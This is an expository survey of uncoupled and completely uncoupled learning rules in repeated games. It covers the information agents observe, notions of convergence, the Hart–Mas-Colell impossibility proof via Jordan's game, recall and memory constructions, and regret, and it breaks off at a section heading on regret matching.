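# Uncoupled Learning in Games: What Agents Must Observe and Whether They Can Still Reach the Social Optimum

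## Games, learning rules and what an agent can observe

An uncoupled learning rule is a procedure by which an agent adjusts its behaviour in a repeated game without using the other agents' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) introduced the term in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. Agents often face this restriction. For example, a firm can usually see its rival's prices but has only a vague idea of the rival's costs. Under stricter versions, the firm can't see the prices either and observes only its own decisions and profits.

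Equilibrium concepts describe where strategic behaviour could settle. They leave open how agents who do not know one another's aims would get there, and whether the outcome would be good for the group. Economists ask these questions about markets. Engineers ask them because they want rules to install in machines, such as the turbines of a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for the ones behind it and nobody has an accurate model of the effect. Young concludes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, a short survey of the field, that the answers depend on fairly subtle differences in what the agents know, how strictly they optimise, which outcome one wants them to reach and what one means by reaching it.

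### The game and its possible outcomes

In a finite game with $n$ agents, each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from a finite list. These actions form an action profile $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and a payoff function $U_i$ assigns agent $i$ a number $U_i(a)$ for every profile. The agents play the same game repeatedly, choosing their actions simultaneously in each round.

The welfare of a profile is the sum of the payoffs,

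$$W(a) = \sum_{i} U_i(a),$$

and a social optimum is a profile with the highest welfare. Pareto efficiency is a weaker property: an outcome has it if no other outcome makes someone better off and no one worse off. The literature is careless about the difference. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, prove a theorem about the social optimum, whatever the title suggests. Adding payoffs up also presumes that they come in a common unit. For turbines this is harmless, since the payoffs are power and their sum is the farm's output. For people it is a real assumption.

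One small game can carry most of the ideas. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma that Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use as a test case. Each of two players can cooperate (action A) or defect (action B), and each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

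Welfare is 1.0 at (A,A), 0.8 at (A,B) and (B,A), and 0.4 at (B,B), so (A,A) is the only social optimum. However, (A,B) and (B,A) are also Pareto efficient. At (A,B), for example, player 2 gets 0.8 and would get less at any other profile. (B,B) is not Pareto efficient, because both players prefer (A,A).

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy here is either a single action or a set of probabilities over actions, and an equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though not necessarily a pure one. Many results concern ε-equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff from B is higher than the payoff from A by 0.3 against a cooperator and by 0.2 against a defector.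 Each agent therefore prefers B whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (B,B), which has the lowest welfare of any profile.

Correlated equilibrium allows for some coordination. A hypothetical mediator draws an action profile from a publicly known distribution and tells each agent only its own part, much as a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having heard its instruction, gains by doing something else. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by opting out before hearing its instruction and committing to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

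In the Prisoner's Dilemma the loosening achieves nothing. Let $\phi$ be any distribution over the four profiles. If player 1 opts out and commits to B, it gains 0.3 whenever the mediator would have drawn (A,A) and 0.2 whenever the mediator would have drawn (A,B). Its expected gain is

$$0.3\,\phi(A,A) + 0.2\,\phi(A,B),$$

which is positive unless player 1 never plays A. The same goes for player 2. Even the most permissive of these equilibrium notions contains only (B,B), and a rule that takes agents to (A,A) has to take them somewhere that is not an equilibrium of the one-round game in any of these senses.

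In a *repeated* Prisoner's Dilemma, the Folk Theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation at (A,A) by threatening to punish whoever defects. But as Marden and colleagues point out, most such equilibria require agents to condition their play on what they see the others do. Agents who cannot see the others, or who do not know what game they are in, cannot carry out the threat.

### Four levels of information

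A learning rule is a function that turns what an agent has observed so far into probabilities for its next action, written $p_i(t)$ for agent $i$ in round $t$. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, defines a rule this way, as a map $F_i$ from an agent's "observation sequence" to a mixed action. The definition does not require the agent to be rational or to forecast anything. Some rules build a model of the opponent and respond to it, while others shift towards actions that have given high payoffs. The levels of information differ only in what $F_i$ may take as input.

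A coupled rule may use everything, including the other agents' payoff functions:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(a(0), \dots, a(t-1);\, U_1, \dots, U_n\big).$$

With this much information, finding an equilibrium is trivial. Hart and Mas-Colell give the example of a game with a single Nash equilibrium $\bar{x}$, where the agents' strategies $x$ follow $\dot{x} = \bar{x} - x$. The strategies always converge to the equilibrium in a straight line, but only because someone has already worked out $\bar{x}$ from all the payoff functions. Foster and Young (2006) similarly object in *Regret Testing* that a theorist who allowed coupled rules could tailor one to each game. The result would be a theory of equilibrium selection that involves no learning.

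An uncoupled rule may use the agent's own payoff function and everyone's past actions:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(a(0), \dots, a(t-1);\, U_i\big).$$

Hart and Mas-Colell defend the restriction in a footnote, arguing that what other agents do is much easier to observe than why they do it. One can check whether a rule is uncoupled by comparing two games in which agent $i$ has the same payoff function but the other agents have different ones. After identical histories, the rule must make agent $i$ behave identically in both. Many familiar rules pass this test, including fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the average of its opponent's past actions. In some games the restriction has no effect. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, notes that in a two-player zero-sum game each player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so anyone who knows one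 player's payoff function knows both.

Between this and the most austere level lies a case that matters a good deal in machine learning. After each round the agent learns what every one of its own actions would have earned, given what the others did. Writing $a_{-i}(t)$ for the others' actions, it sees the vector

$$u_i(t) = \big(U_i(b, a_{-i}(t))\big)_{b}$$

with one entry for each action $b$ on its list, and its rule has the form $p_i(t) = F_i(u_i(0), \dots, u_i(t-1))$. A commuter is roughly in this position if an app shows, on arrival, how long each of the other routes would have taken. An agent at the uncoupled level can compute the vector for itself by putting the observed actions into its own payoff function. The reverse does not hold: the vector need not reveal who did what.

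A completely uncoupled rule uses only the agent's own past actions and the payoffs it actually received:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, U_i(a(\tau))\}_{\tau = 0, \dots, t-1}\big).$$

Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, specifies that the agent knows its own list of actions. It knows very little else. It has seen the payoffs it received but does not know its payoff function, and it may not know how many other agents there are, or whether there are any. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, argues that this situation is common and gives commuters, competing firms and traders in a financial market as examples. The wind farm is probably the clearest example. According to Marden and colleagues, the turbines have no communication system for sharing their settings, and the engineers do not understand the aerodynamics well enough to write down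 how the total power depends on those settings.

Uncoupled learning restricts the information an agent's rule can use, but the agent's payoffs can still depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's payoff from cooperating is 0.5 or 0 depending on player 2's action, however little player 1 can observe. In *The Harder Path*, a study of two-player zero-sum games, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) concede that their formal ban on communication does not strictly prevent it. Because one learner's losses depend on the other's actions, a player could send bits of information through odd choices of play. Completely uncoupled agents can communicate only through such effects on each other's payoffs. How much they can achieve depends on whether these effects connect them all, a condition called interdependence.

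### One round, seen from each level

Suppose that in the first round player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. The profile is (A,B) and the payoffs are 0 and 0.8. The table lists the information player 1 has afterwards.

| Player 1's level | What player 1 knows after (A,B) | What player 1 cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | The whole matrix, and that player 2 played B | Nothing about the game; only player 2's future play |
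| Uncoupled | Its own four payoffs (0.5, 0, 0.8, 0.2), and that player 2 played B | That player 2 earned 0.8; which profile is the social optimum |
| Sees its payoff vector | A earned 0, and B would have earned 0.2 | That player 2 played B; the payoffs 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Completely uncoupled | It played A and received 0 | What B would have earned; whether anyone else is playing |

At the uncoupled level, player 1 knows that B is its better action whatever player 2 does. It cannot work out that (A,A) is best for the pair, because it has never seen player 2's payoffs. Depending on those payoffs, any of the four profiles could have the highest welfare.

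The last two rows call for quite different behaviour, although they look similar. A player who sees the vector learns about B without playing it. A completely uncoupled player has to try B to find out, and the trial also changes player 2's payoff. Player 2 may then change its behaviour, which would make the measurement unreliable. Suppose player 1 sticks with A for a second round and now receives 0.5. With fixed, noise-free payoffs, it can infer that somebody else has changed their action, but not who or why.

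### One word, several meanings

The names for these levels have changed over time, and some now have incompatible meanings in economics, control engineering and machine learning.

The level at which agents observe the least has several names, all with the same meaning. Foster and Young called a rule "radically uncoupled" if it depends on neither the opponent's payoffs nor the opponent's actions. Young later used "payoff-based" as a synonym, and by the early 2010s "completely uncoupled" had become common. Talebi also mentions the name "unknown game". Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, still use "radically uncoupled" for players who observe only their realised payoffs.

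The term "uncoupled" has more than one meaning. Some recent work, such as *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), keeps the original sense, in which a player's update may depend on the full strategy profile and on that player's own payoff function. In research on online learning, the term mostly refers to updates based on the player's payoff vector. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, describe uncoupled dynamics as ones in which each player updates from its "own full payoff vector". Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, also call their rule uncoupled, and in their setting every player observes its exact payoff vector after each round.

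In these papers the vector contains *expected* payoffs, computed from the opponents' probabilities rather than the actions they drew. If player 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma tosses a fair coin between A and B, player 1 sees 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, whichever way the coin lands. Unlike the economists' uncoupled level, this feedback hides the opponent's action, but it gives more information about the opponent's probabilities than a single observed action would.

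The term "strongly uncoupled" goes back to a 2011 paper by Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (2022) describes it as players having no information about the game, even about their own utilities, and deciding only from the utilities they receive as feedback. In Tsuchiya's formal version, the feedback is again the whole vector, although the 2022 description could also fit completely uncoupled learning. Fiegel and colleagues use plain "uncoupled" for two learners who neither communicate nor see each other's actions, but each learner receives only its realised loss, so their setting is completely uncoupled.

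These distinctions matter because a guarantee for agents who see their payoff vectors does not carry over to a turbine that receives only one number per round. When an abstract describes learning as "uncoupled", it is often unclear which of the two kinds of feedback the result assumes.

### What it means to reach an outcome

The definition of success also varies between theorems in this field, and changing it can turn an impossibility result into a possibility result.

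The most demanding standard is convergence of play. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) defines play as converging almost surely to pure Nash equilibria if, with probability one, the agents play some pure equilibrium in every round from a certain point on. This definition does not work for equilibria in which agents randomise, because their actions keep changing even after their strategies have settled. For these equilibria, the requirement is instead that the probabilities $p_i(t)$ converge.

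A more lenient standard requires only that the long-run frequencies of play approach an equilibrium distribution, where the frequency $\Phi_t[a]$ is the share of the first $t$ rounds in which the agents played profile $a$. These frequencies can converge even if behaviour never settles. If two players alternate forever between (A,B) and (B,A), they change profile every round, but the frequency of each profile converges to one half. Each player plays A half the time, yet (A,A) never occurs, whereas it would occur in about a quarter of the rounds if the players tossed independent coins. Averages over time can therefore contain correlation that no single round contained, which is why Soleymani and Piliouras can say that average play satisfies a coarse correlated equilibrium condition even when the current strategies do not converge. Talebi simulates one such rule in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum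 game, and finds that the overall frequencies converge while averages over a moving window of 200 rounds stay quite unstable.

Fiegel and colleagues show that, for completely uncoupled learners in two-player zero-sum games, convergence is slower when the strategies actually in use must approach equilibrium, rather than only their averages. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the total amount the two players could gain by switching strategies. Averaged strategies can close this gap at a rate of about $t^{-1/2}$, but for the strategies in use, no rule can guarantee a (root-mean-square) rate better than about $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 then takes on the order of a hundred million rounds instead of ten thousand. The slowdown arises because, in some games, as one player approaches its equilibrium strategy, the other player's actions become almost equally good, so the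 payoffs no longer show which is better. If the players can see each other's actions, they can estimate the payoff matrix directly and recover the faster rate.

A third standard asks that agents be at the desired outcome most of the time. Young defines a property as holding at least a share $r$ of the time if, in almost every run of the process, the proportion of rounds in which it holds eventually stays above any level below $r$. The agents may keep leaving the outcome forever, as long as they soon return. Foster and Young prove a related result, that at any sufficiently late date the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and stress that this is not convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell had already remarked that some uncoupled rules are near Nash equilibrium most of the time without converging to it. The difference hardly matters to an engineer, since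 a wind farm that runs at its best setting 99% of the time is doing well.

Stochastic stability is the version of this idea behind most results on the social optimum. The rules in question give each agent a little internal memory: a benchmark action and payoff that it currently treats as normal, and a mood that governs how much it searches. A state $z$ of the whole system lists these for every agent. The agents also experiment now and then, at a frequency set by a small number ε. Because experiments can eventually carry the system from any state to any other, its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started, and the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value $\mu^{\varepsilon}(z)$. A state is stochastically stable if

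$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \mu^{\varepsilon}(z) > 0,$$

that is, if it keeps a positive share of the time as experimentation becomes rare. When every stochastically stable state has the agents playing a social optimum, they will play one in nearly every round, provided that ε is small enough and one waits long enough. Shah and Marden adopt this as their main notion of convergence.

A toy case with two states shows how the definition works. Suppose that one experiment is enough to leave state Y, so the system leaves it with probability ε per round, while leaving state X takes two simultaneous experiments and has probability $\varepsilon^2$. (The exponents, 1 and 2, are the resistances of the two transitions.) In the long run the flows between the states must balance, which gives

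$$\mu^{\varepsilon}(X) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon}.$$

This share tends to 1 as ε shrinks, so X is stochastically stable and Y is not. With ε = 0.01, the system spends about 99% of its time in X, staying for 10,000 rounds on average before leaving. But a system that starts in Y takes 100 rounds on average to reach X. Cutting ε to 0.001 raises the share to 99.9% and the average wait to 1,000 rounds. The definition of stochastic stability depends only on the limit of the share, so it does not account for the longer wait.

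## Why observing every action does not guarantee Nash equilibrium

An uncoupled agent sees what everyone does and knows its own payoff function. It can therefore check whether its strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and if every agent passes this check, they are at a Nash equilibrium. But agents who keep adjusting their strategies may never reach one. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth adjustment rule for such agents, without memory or randomness, leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

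Economists already knew of many cases in which learning rules failed to reach Nash equilibrium, starting with an example by Lloyd Shapley in 1964. The rules in those examples all moved agents towards better replies, so that behaviour could have caused the failures. Hart and Mas-Colell assumed nothing about how sensibly the agents behave and showed that the restriction on information is enough to cause the failure.

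### The theorem and the game behind it

Time is continuous in the 2003 model. The state $x$ lists every agent's current mixed strategy, and agent $i$ changes its own strategy according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x;\, U_i).$$

Here the agents have more information than they would from observing actions alone, because they see the exact probabilities with which the others choose their actions. To count as convergent on a family of games, the rule must bring the agents to the equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family, and hold them there. A further technical requirement is that small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially fast. This happens exactly when all eigenvalues of the Jacobian $J$ have negative real parts, where $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of $F_i$ with respect to $x_j$ at the equilibrium.

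The proof uses a game that James Jordan published in 1993. Three players each choose H or T. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for playing H when the next player plays T, 1 for playing T when the next player plays H, and nothing for a match. In Jordan's game every $a_i$ is 1, and the family consists of all games in which the $a_i$ are close to 1. Write $x_i$ for the probability that player $i$ plays H, counting player 4 as player 1. Player $i$ then earns an average of $a_i(1 - x_{i+1})$ from playing H and $x_{i+1}$ from playing T.

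Three players in a circle can't all differ from their neighbours, so there is no pure equilibrium. A player is willing to randomise only if H and T pay it equally, which requires $a_i(1 - x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}$. The only equilibrium is therefore

$$x_{i+1}^* = \frac{a_i}{1 + a_i}.$$

So player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on $a_3$, a number in player 3's payoff function, because player 1 has to keep player 3 indifferent. But player 1 does not know $a_3$, and its own payoff does not depend on $a_3$.

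### The proof

In Jordan's game, all three players play H with probability 1/2 at equilibrium. If $a_3$ is raised to 1.5 and everything else stays the same, player 1 plays H with probability 0.6 in the new equilibrium, while the other two stay at 1/2. A convergent rule must be stationary there, so $F_1 = 0$ at (0.6, 1/2, 1/2).

Player 1's payoff function is the same in both games, though, and its rule has nothing else to go on except the current strategies. It must therefore stand still at (0.6, 1/2, 1/2) in Jordan's original game too, where this point is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for any $y$ near 1/2, by setting $a_3 = y/(1-y)$. Hence, in the original game,

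$$F_1(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12;\, U_1) = 0 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ near } \tfrac12,$$

which means that $\partial F_1 / \partial x_1 = 0$ at the equilibrium. By symmetry the other two players' rules have the same property, so the diagonal of $J$ consists of zeros. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here zero, and so their real parts cannot all be negative. This contradicts the assumption that the rule converges.

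Varying $a_2$ as well shows that player 1 cannot react to small displacements of player 3 either. That leaves only three entries of $J$ that might not be zero:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^3 = cde.$$

The three cube roots of a nonzero number lie 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part and some deviations grow. (If $cde = 0$, every eigenvalue is zero.) In gradient play, for example, each player shifts towards the action with the higher current payoff. Up to a constant factor, this gives $dx_i/dt = \tfrac12 - x_{i+1}$, with eigenvalues $-1$ and $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$, so the players spiral away from equilibrium. Fictitious play also fails in this game, where it converges to a six-sided cycle according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026).

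The Jacobian of the coupled rule $\dot{x} = \bar{x} - x$ from the previous section has $-1$ in every diagonal entry. The rule pulls each player back towards its own equilibrium position, which an uncoupled player does not know.

The theorem rules out a single uncoupled rule that converges to equilibrium in every game near Jordan's game, however small the neighbourhood. The rule $dx_i/dt = \tfrac12 - x_i$ is uncoupled and converges to the equilibrium of Jordan's game, but it goes to the same point in all the neighbouring games, where that point is not the equilibrium. Uncoupled rules do converge in some special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games solvable by eliminating dominated actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that knowing the game belongs to such a class can amount to information about the other agents' payoffs.

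The proof relies on three assumptions besides uncoupledness. First, motion is deterministic, so a player that should rest at a point in one game also rests there in every game it can't distinguish from that one. Second, the rule has no memory, so player 1 can't use the path of past play, which might have revealed something about $a_3$. Third, the rule is smooth and converges exponentially. Without this assumption, the eigenvalue argument has a gap, because a rule that slows down enough near equilibrium can have a Jacobian whose eigenvalues are all zero.

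### Random search with a short memory

In their 2006 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell kept uncoupledness but let agents randomise, and then allowed increasingly long recall. Play now proceeds in rounds, and agents see the actions the others actually took. A rule has $R$-recall if it depends only on the last $R$ rounds.

No agent can recognise an equilibrium alone, because it can only check whether its own action is a best reply. This makes it hard for agents to search at random for an equilibrium and stop when they reach one. With 1-recall, random search cannot guarantee that they settle on even a pure equilibrium, as the following game shows.

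| | Player 2 plays α | Player 2 plays β | Player 2 plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays α | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 plays β | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 plays γ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (γ,γ), and at every profile at least one player is already best-replying. Suppose it is player 1. One can change player 2's payoffs so that the current profile becomes the only pure equilibrium, and in that game player 1 must stay put. Player 1 can't distinguish the two games, so it must also stay put in the original game. Therefore, only a player who is not best-replying can move. If player 2 moves to γ, player 1 earns 1 whatever it does, so its current action is a best reply and it can't move. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the players never reach (γ,γ) from any other profile.

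The example depends on ties between best replies. In two-player games where every best reply is unique and a pure equilibrium exists, 1-recall is enough if each player repeats their action when it was a best reply and otherwise picks an action at random. With three players, 1-recall is not enough even when every best reply is unique.

A second round of recall solves the problem in every game that has a pure equilibrium. An agent repeats its action if all agents played the same profile in the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise, it chooses uniformly at random among all its actions. Once a pure equilibrium has been played twice in a row, everyone repeats it forever. From any other state, there is a positive chance of this happening within three rounds, so it eventually happens with probability one. Because agents check for a best reply only after a profile is repeated,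 a best-replying agent no longer has to keep its action the first time a profile is played.

Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge that this is a form of exhaustive search. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so playing a particular one twice in a row by chance takes on the order of a million rounds. Making the search more sensible is also hard. In Jordan's game, even forbidding agents to play their currently worst action rules out convergence, because with two actions it forces them to play the best one.

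### What is possible for mixed equilibria

Whether agents can reach a mixed equilibrium depends on what has to converge. The simplest construction uses blocks of $K$ rounds, where $K$ is large enough for the action frequencies in a block to approximate any mixed strategy. An agent continues the cycle if the last $K$ rounds repeated the $K$ before them and its own frequencies in the block are nearly a best reply to the others'. Otherwise it randomises. Eventually the agents lock into a cycle, and their long-run frequencies form an approximate equilibrium.

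Each player's action frequencies can match a Nash equilibrium even when their joint play does not. Take Matching Pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match, and suppose the players alternate between (H,H) and (T,T). Each plays H half the time, which is a best reply to the other's frequencies, so both continue and player 2 loses every round. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by letting each agent insert random delays, which breaks the synchronisation and makes the frequencies of whole action profiles converge as well.

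The most demanding version requires the probabilities agents use in each round to converge to an approximate equilibrium. No rule with finite recall achieves this in every game, by the same argument as before. In a game with a fully mixed equilibrium, some profile $\bar{a}$ will sooner or later occur $R$ times in a row by chance. Another game can give player 1 the same payoffs but have $\bar{a}$ as its only equilibrium. After $R$ rounds of $\bar{a}$, player 1 should nearly always repeat its action in the second game but not in the first, and it cannot tell which game it is in.

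Finite *memory* is enough, however. An agent with finite recall forgets everything older than $R$ rounds, whereas one with finite memory can store a fact indefinitely. In Hart and Mas-Colell's construction, the agents search as before until they find a suitable block. They then stop updating their memory, and from then on each draws its actions independently with the stored frequencies.

These rules are impractical ways to learn. With three agents, two actions each and payoffs of at most 1, the paper's bound shows that blocks of 120 rounds are long enough for an equilibrium accurate to within 0.1. The chance that uniformly random play repeats such a block is $8^{-120}$, less than one in $10^{108}$. The rules also reach only approximate equilibria. Exact equilibria require unlimited recall and a rule that changes with the date. That weakens the restriction on information, because agents could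 then use the opening rounds to signal their payoff functions through their actions.

### Agents with extra internal variables

Memory can also help without any randomness. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study deterministic agents that see their payoff vector $p_i$ and keep internal variables alongside their strategies. (The full title continues "Except When They Do".) In the easiest case to interpret, agent $i$ keeps a smoothed record $z_i$ of its past payoffs,

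$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \lambda (p_i - z_i),$$

and then follows gradient play as if its payoffs were $p_i + \gamma\lambda(p_i - z_i)$. The term $\lambda(p_i - z_i)$ approximates the rate at which payoffs are changing, so the agent is responding to a forecast of its payoffs $\gamma$ time units ahead. At equilibrium the payoffs stop changing and the correction vanishes.

In Jordan's game, where plain gradient play spirals outwards, this can be enough to reverse the spiral. In a simulation with $\lambda = 50$ and $\gamma = 5$, a single player using a close relative of this rule brought all three players to equilibrium while the others kept to plain gradient play. The same rule also worked in randomly perturbed versions of the game. The 2003 theorem rules out memoryless rules in this setting, but its proof no longer applies because the Jacobian now has rows for the internal variables, whose diagonal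 entries can be negative.

Toonsi and Shamma's general result concerns completely mixed equilibria, which give every action positive probability. If such an equilibrium has no other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, there are uncoupled higher-order rules that converge to it from nearby starting points, both in that game and in sufficiently similar games.

The guarantee is local, and it includes no method for finding the right parameters. The lack of a method seems serious, because an uncoupled rule loses much of its appeal if someone who knows the whole game has to tune the agents' internal variables to it. No linear rule of this kind works in every game either. For any such rule that converges in Jordan's game, multiplying player 1's payoffs by some constant makes the equilibrium unstable. One example rule is stable in the original game but fails if the constant is above roughly 3 or below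 roughly 0.11. This sensitivity is odd, because rescaling one player's payoffs changes nothing strategically.

The learning rules needed to reach some equilibria can make an agent choose badly even when the choice is simple. A game where two players want to choose the same action has a mixed equilibrium in which each chooses by tossing a coin. Agents can learn to stay at this equilibrium, but only if at least one has internal variables that are unstable on their own. Toonsi and Shamma gave such an agent a constant payoff of 0 for one action and 1 for the other, and it ended up always playing the action with payoff 0.

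### When even knowing every payoff function is not enough

Convergence can fail even when agents know each other's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops uncoupledness, so agents may use every payoff function, but requires the dynamic to be deterministic, continuous and memoryless, with every Nash equilibrium a rest point. The paper gives a two-player game with three actions each in which no such dynamic converges to the set of Nash equilibria.

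The game's equilibria form a closed loop. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes it as a six-sided path in four-dimensional space. Convergence here means that some quantity falls steadily along every path outside the loop and is constant on it. If such a quantity existed, the motion would continuously carry the whole strategy space into an arbitrarily thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the tube has a hole through it and the strategy space has none, just as a rubber disc can't be shrunk onto its own rim without tearing. The result extends to approximate equilibria, with an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The extended result holds for a set of games of positive measure, but it requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point too.

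The result is narrower than its title suggests. A continuum of equilibria occurs only in degenerate games, where numerical coincidences in the payoffs create extra ties, and almost all games are nondegenerate. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues themselves give a dynamic that works by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that this dynamic reaches an equilibrium from every starting point even in the degenerate game. It fails only under the stricter definition of convergence, which treats all equilibria on the loop as equally final. The theorem also does not cover random rules, so it does not contradict the 2006 results.

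Agents can move straight to an equilibrium only if someone has already computed it, which is the same objection that made coupled rules uninteresting. Biggar and colleagues make this precise using PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists generally doubt that a fast algorithm exists for the whole class, but there would be one if agents could quickly compute each step of the straight path in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that quickly computable steps would imply such an algorithm for *every* dynamic that always converges to Nash equilibrium, even one that takes exponentially many steps. They did not prove this, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to succeed. If they are right, the barrier for fully informed agents in ordinary games is the computation needed to choose each move.

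### Quantum strategies

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* extends the 2003 argument to games whose strategies are quantum states. The three-player proof holds almost unchanged when each player controls a qubit. The paper then adds a physical restriction. A player receives a copy of the opponent's state rather than a description of it, and can only do to it what quantum mechanics permits. In the games it studies, Alice's best reply is the transpose of Bob's state, and no device can transpose an unknown state. Without memory, any uncoupled rule that leaves the equilibria of four such games fixed never changes Alice's strategy. Two classical bits of memory are enough for those four games, because Alice can store a guess about Bob's state and test it, but no finite memory is enough when Bob's target may be any pure qubit state.

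### Missing the equilibrium and missing the optimum

These theorems all concern Nash equilibrium, and whether agents reach one is a poor guide to their welfare. In the three-by-three game where 1-recall fails, the unreachable equilibrium (γ,γ) is also the social optimum, so missing it lowers welfare from 2 to 1. In Jordan's game, missing the equilibrium need not lower welfare, which averages 1.5 at the equilibrium but is 2 at any profile where the players don't all choose the same action.

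Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe an asymmetric version of Jordan's game in which the gap between welfare at equilibrium and the social optimum can be arbitrarily large. Playing T against H gives a payoff of $M$ instead of 1. At the unique equilibrium each player earns $M/(M+1)$, so total welfare stays below 3 for any $M$, while the social optimum is $M + 1$. For $M = 9$, equilibrium welfare is 2.7 and the optimum is 10. Simple regret-minimising rules never converge in this game, but they approach a cycle on which welfare is optimal.

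Reaching Nash equilibrium does not guarantee high welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that move towards their better action easily find the equilibrium (B,B), the worst profile for welfare. The 2003 theorem does not rule out uncoupled rules that lead agents to (A,A) instead, or to correlated equilibria, which regret-based rules reach with the same information. Hart and Mas-Colell tentatively propose a conservation law for coordination, under which the dynamic must supply coordination if the equilibrium concept contains none.

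## Learning from regret: the equilibria reached and the welfare they secure

Uncoupled agents can reach correlated equilibrium in every finite game by using a rule simple enough to compute by hand. Each agent calculates from past play how much more it would have earned by acting differently. Because all agents react to the same history, their actions can become correlated without a mediator. How good the outcome is for the group varies a great deal from game to game.

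### Two kinds of regret

External regret compares an agent's earnings over $T$ rounds with those of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_i(k, a_{-i}(t)) - U_i(a(t))\big].$$

The comparison holds the others' actions fixed, even if they would in fact have reacted.

Internal regret replaces one action at a time. For two actions $j$ and $k$, let

$$D_i^T(j,k) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T:\; a_i(t) = j} \big[U_i(k, a_{-i}(t)) - U_i(j, a_{-i}(t))\big].$$

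This is the average gain agent $i$ would have made by playing $k$ in every round in which it played $j$. The internal regret $R_i^T(j,k)$ equals $D_i^T(j,k)$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

Adding up $D_i^T(j,k)$ over all $j$ gives the average gain from having played $k$ throughout. An agent without internal regret therefore has no external regret either, but an agent without external regret can still have internal regret. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives an example with four agents and six resources, numbered 0 to 5. Each agent chooses one resource and pays a cost equal to the number of agents on it. Suppose the agents always occupy either the three even-numbered or the three odd-numbered resources, with two agents on one resource and one on each of the other two, and all such arrangements are equally common. Each agent pays 1.5 on average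 and would have paid the same by sticking to any one resource, so its external regret is zero. But whenever it used resource 2, resource 3 was empty and would have cost only 1. This pattern of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

### Regret matching

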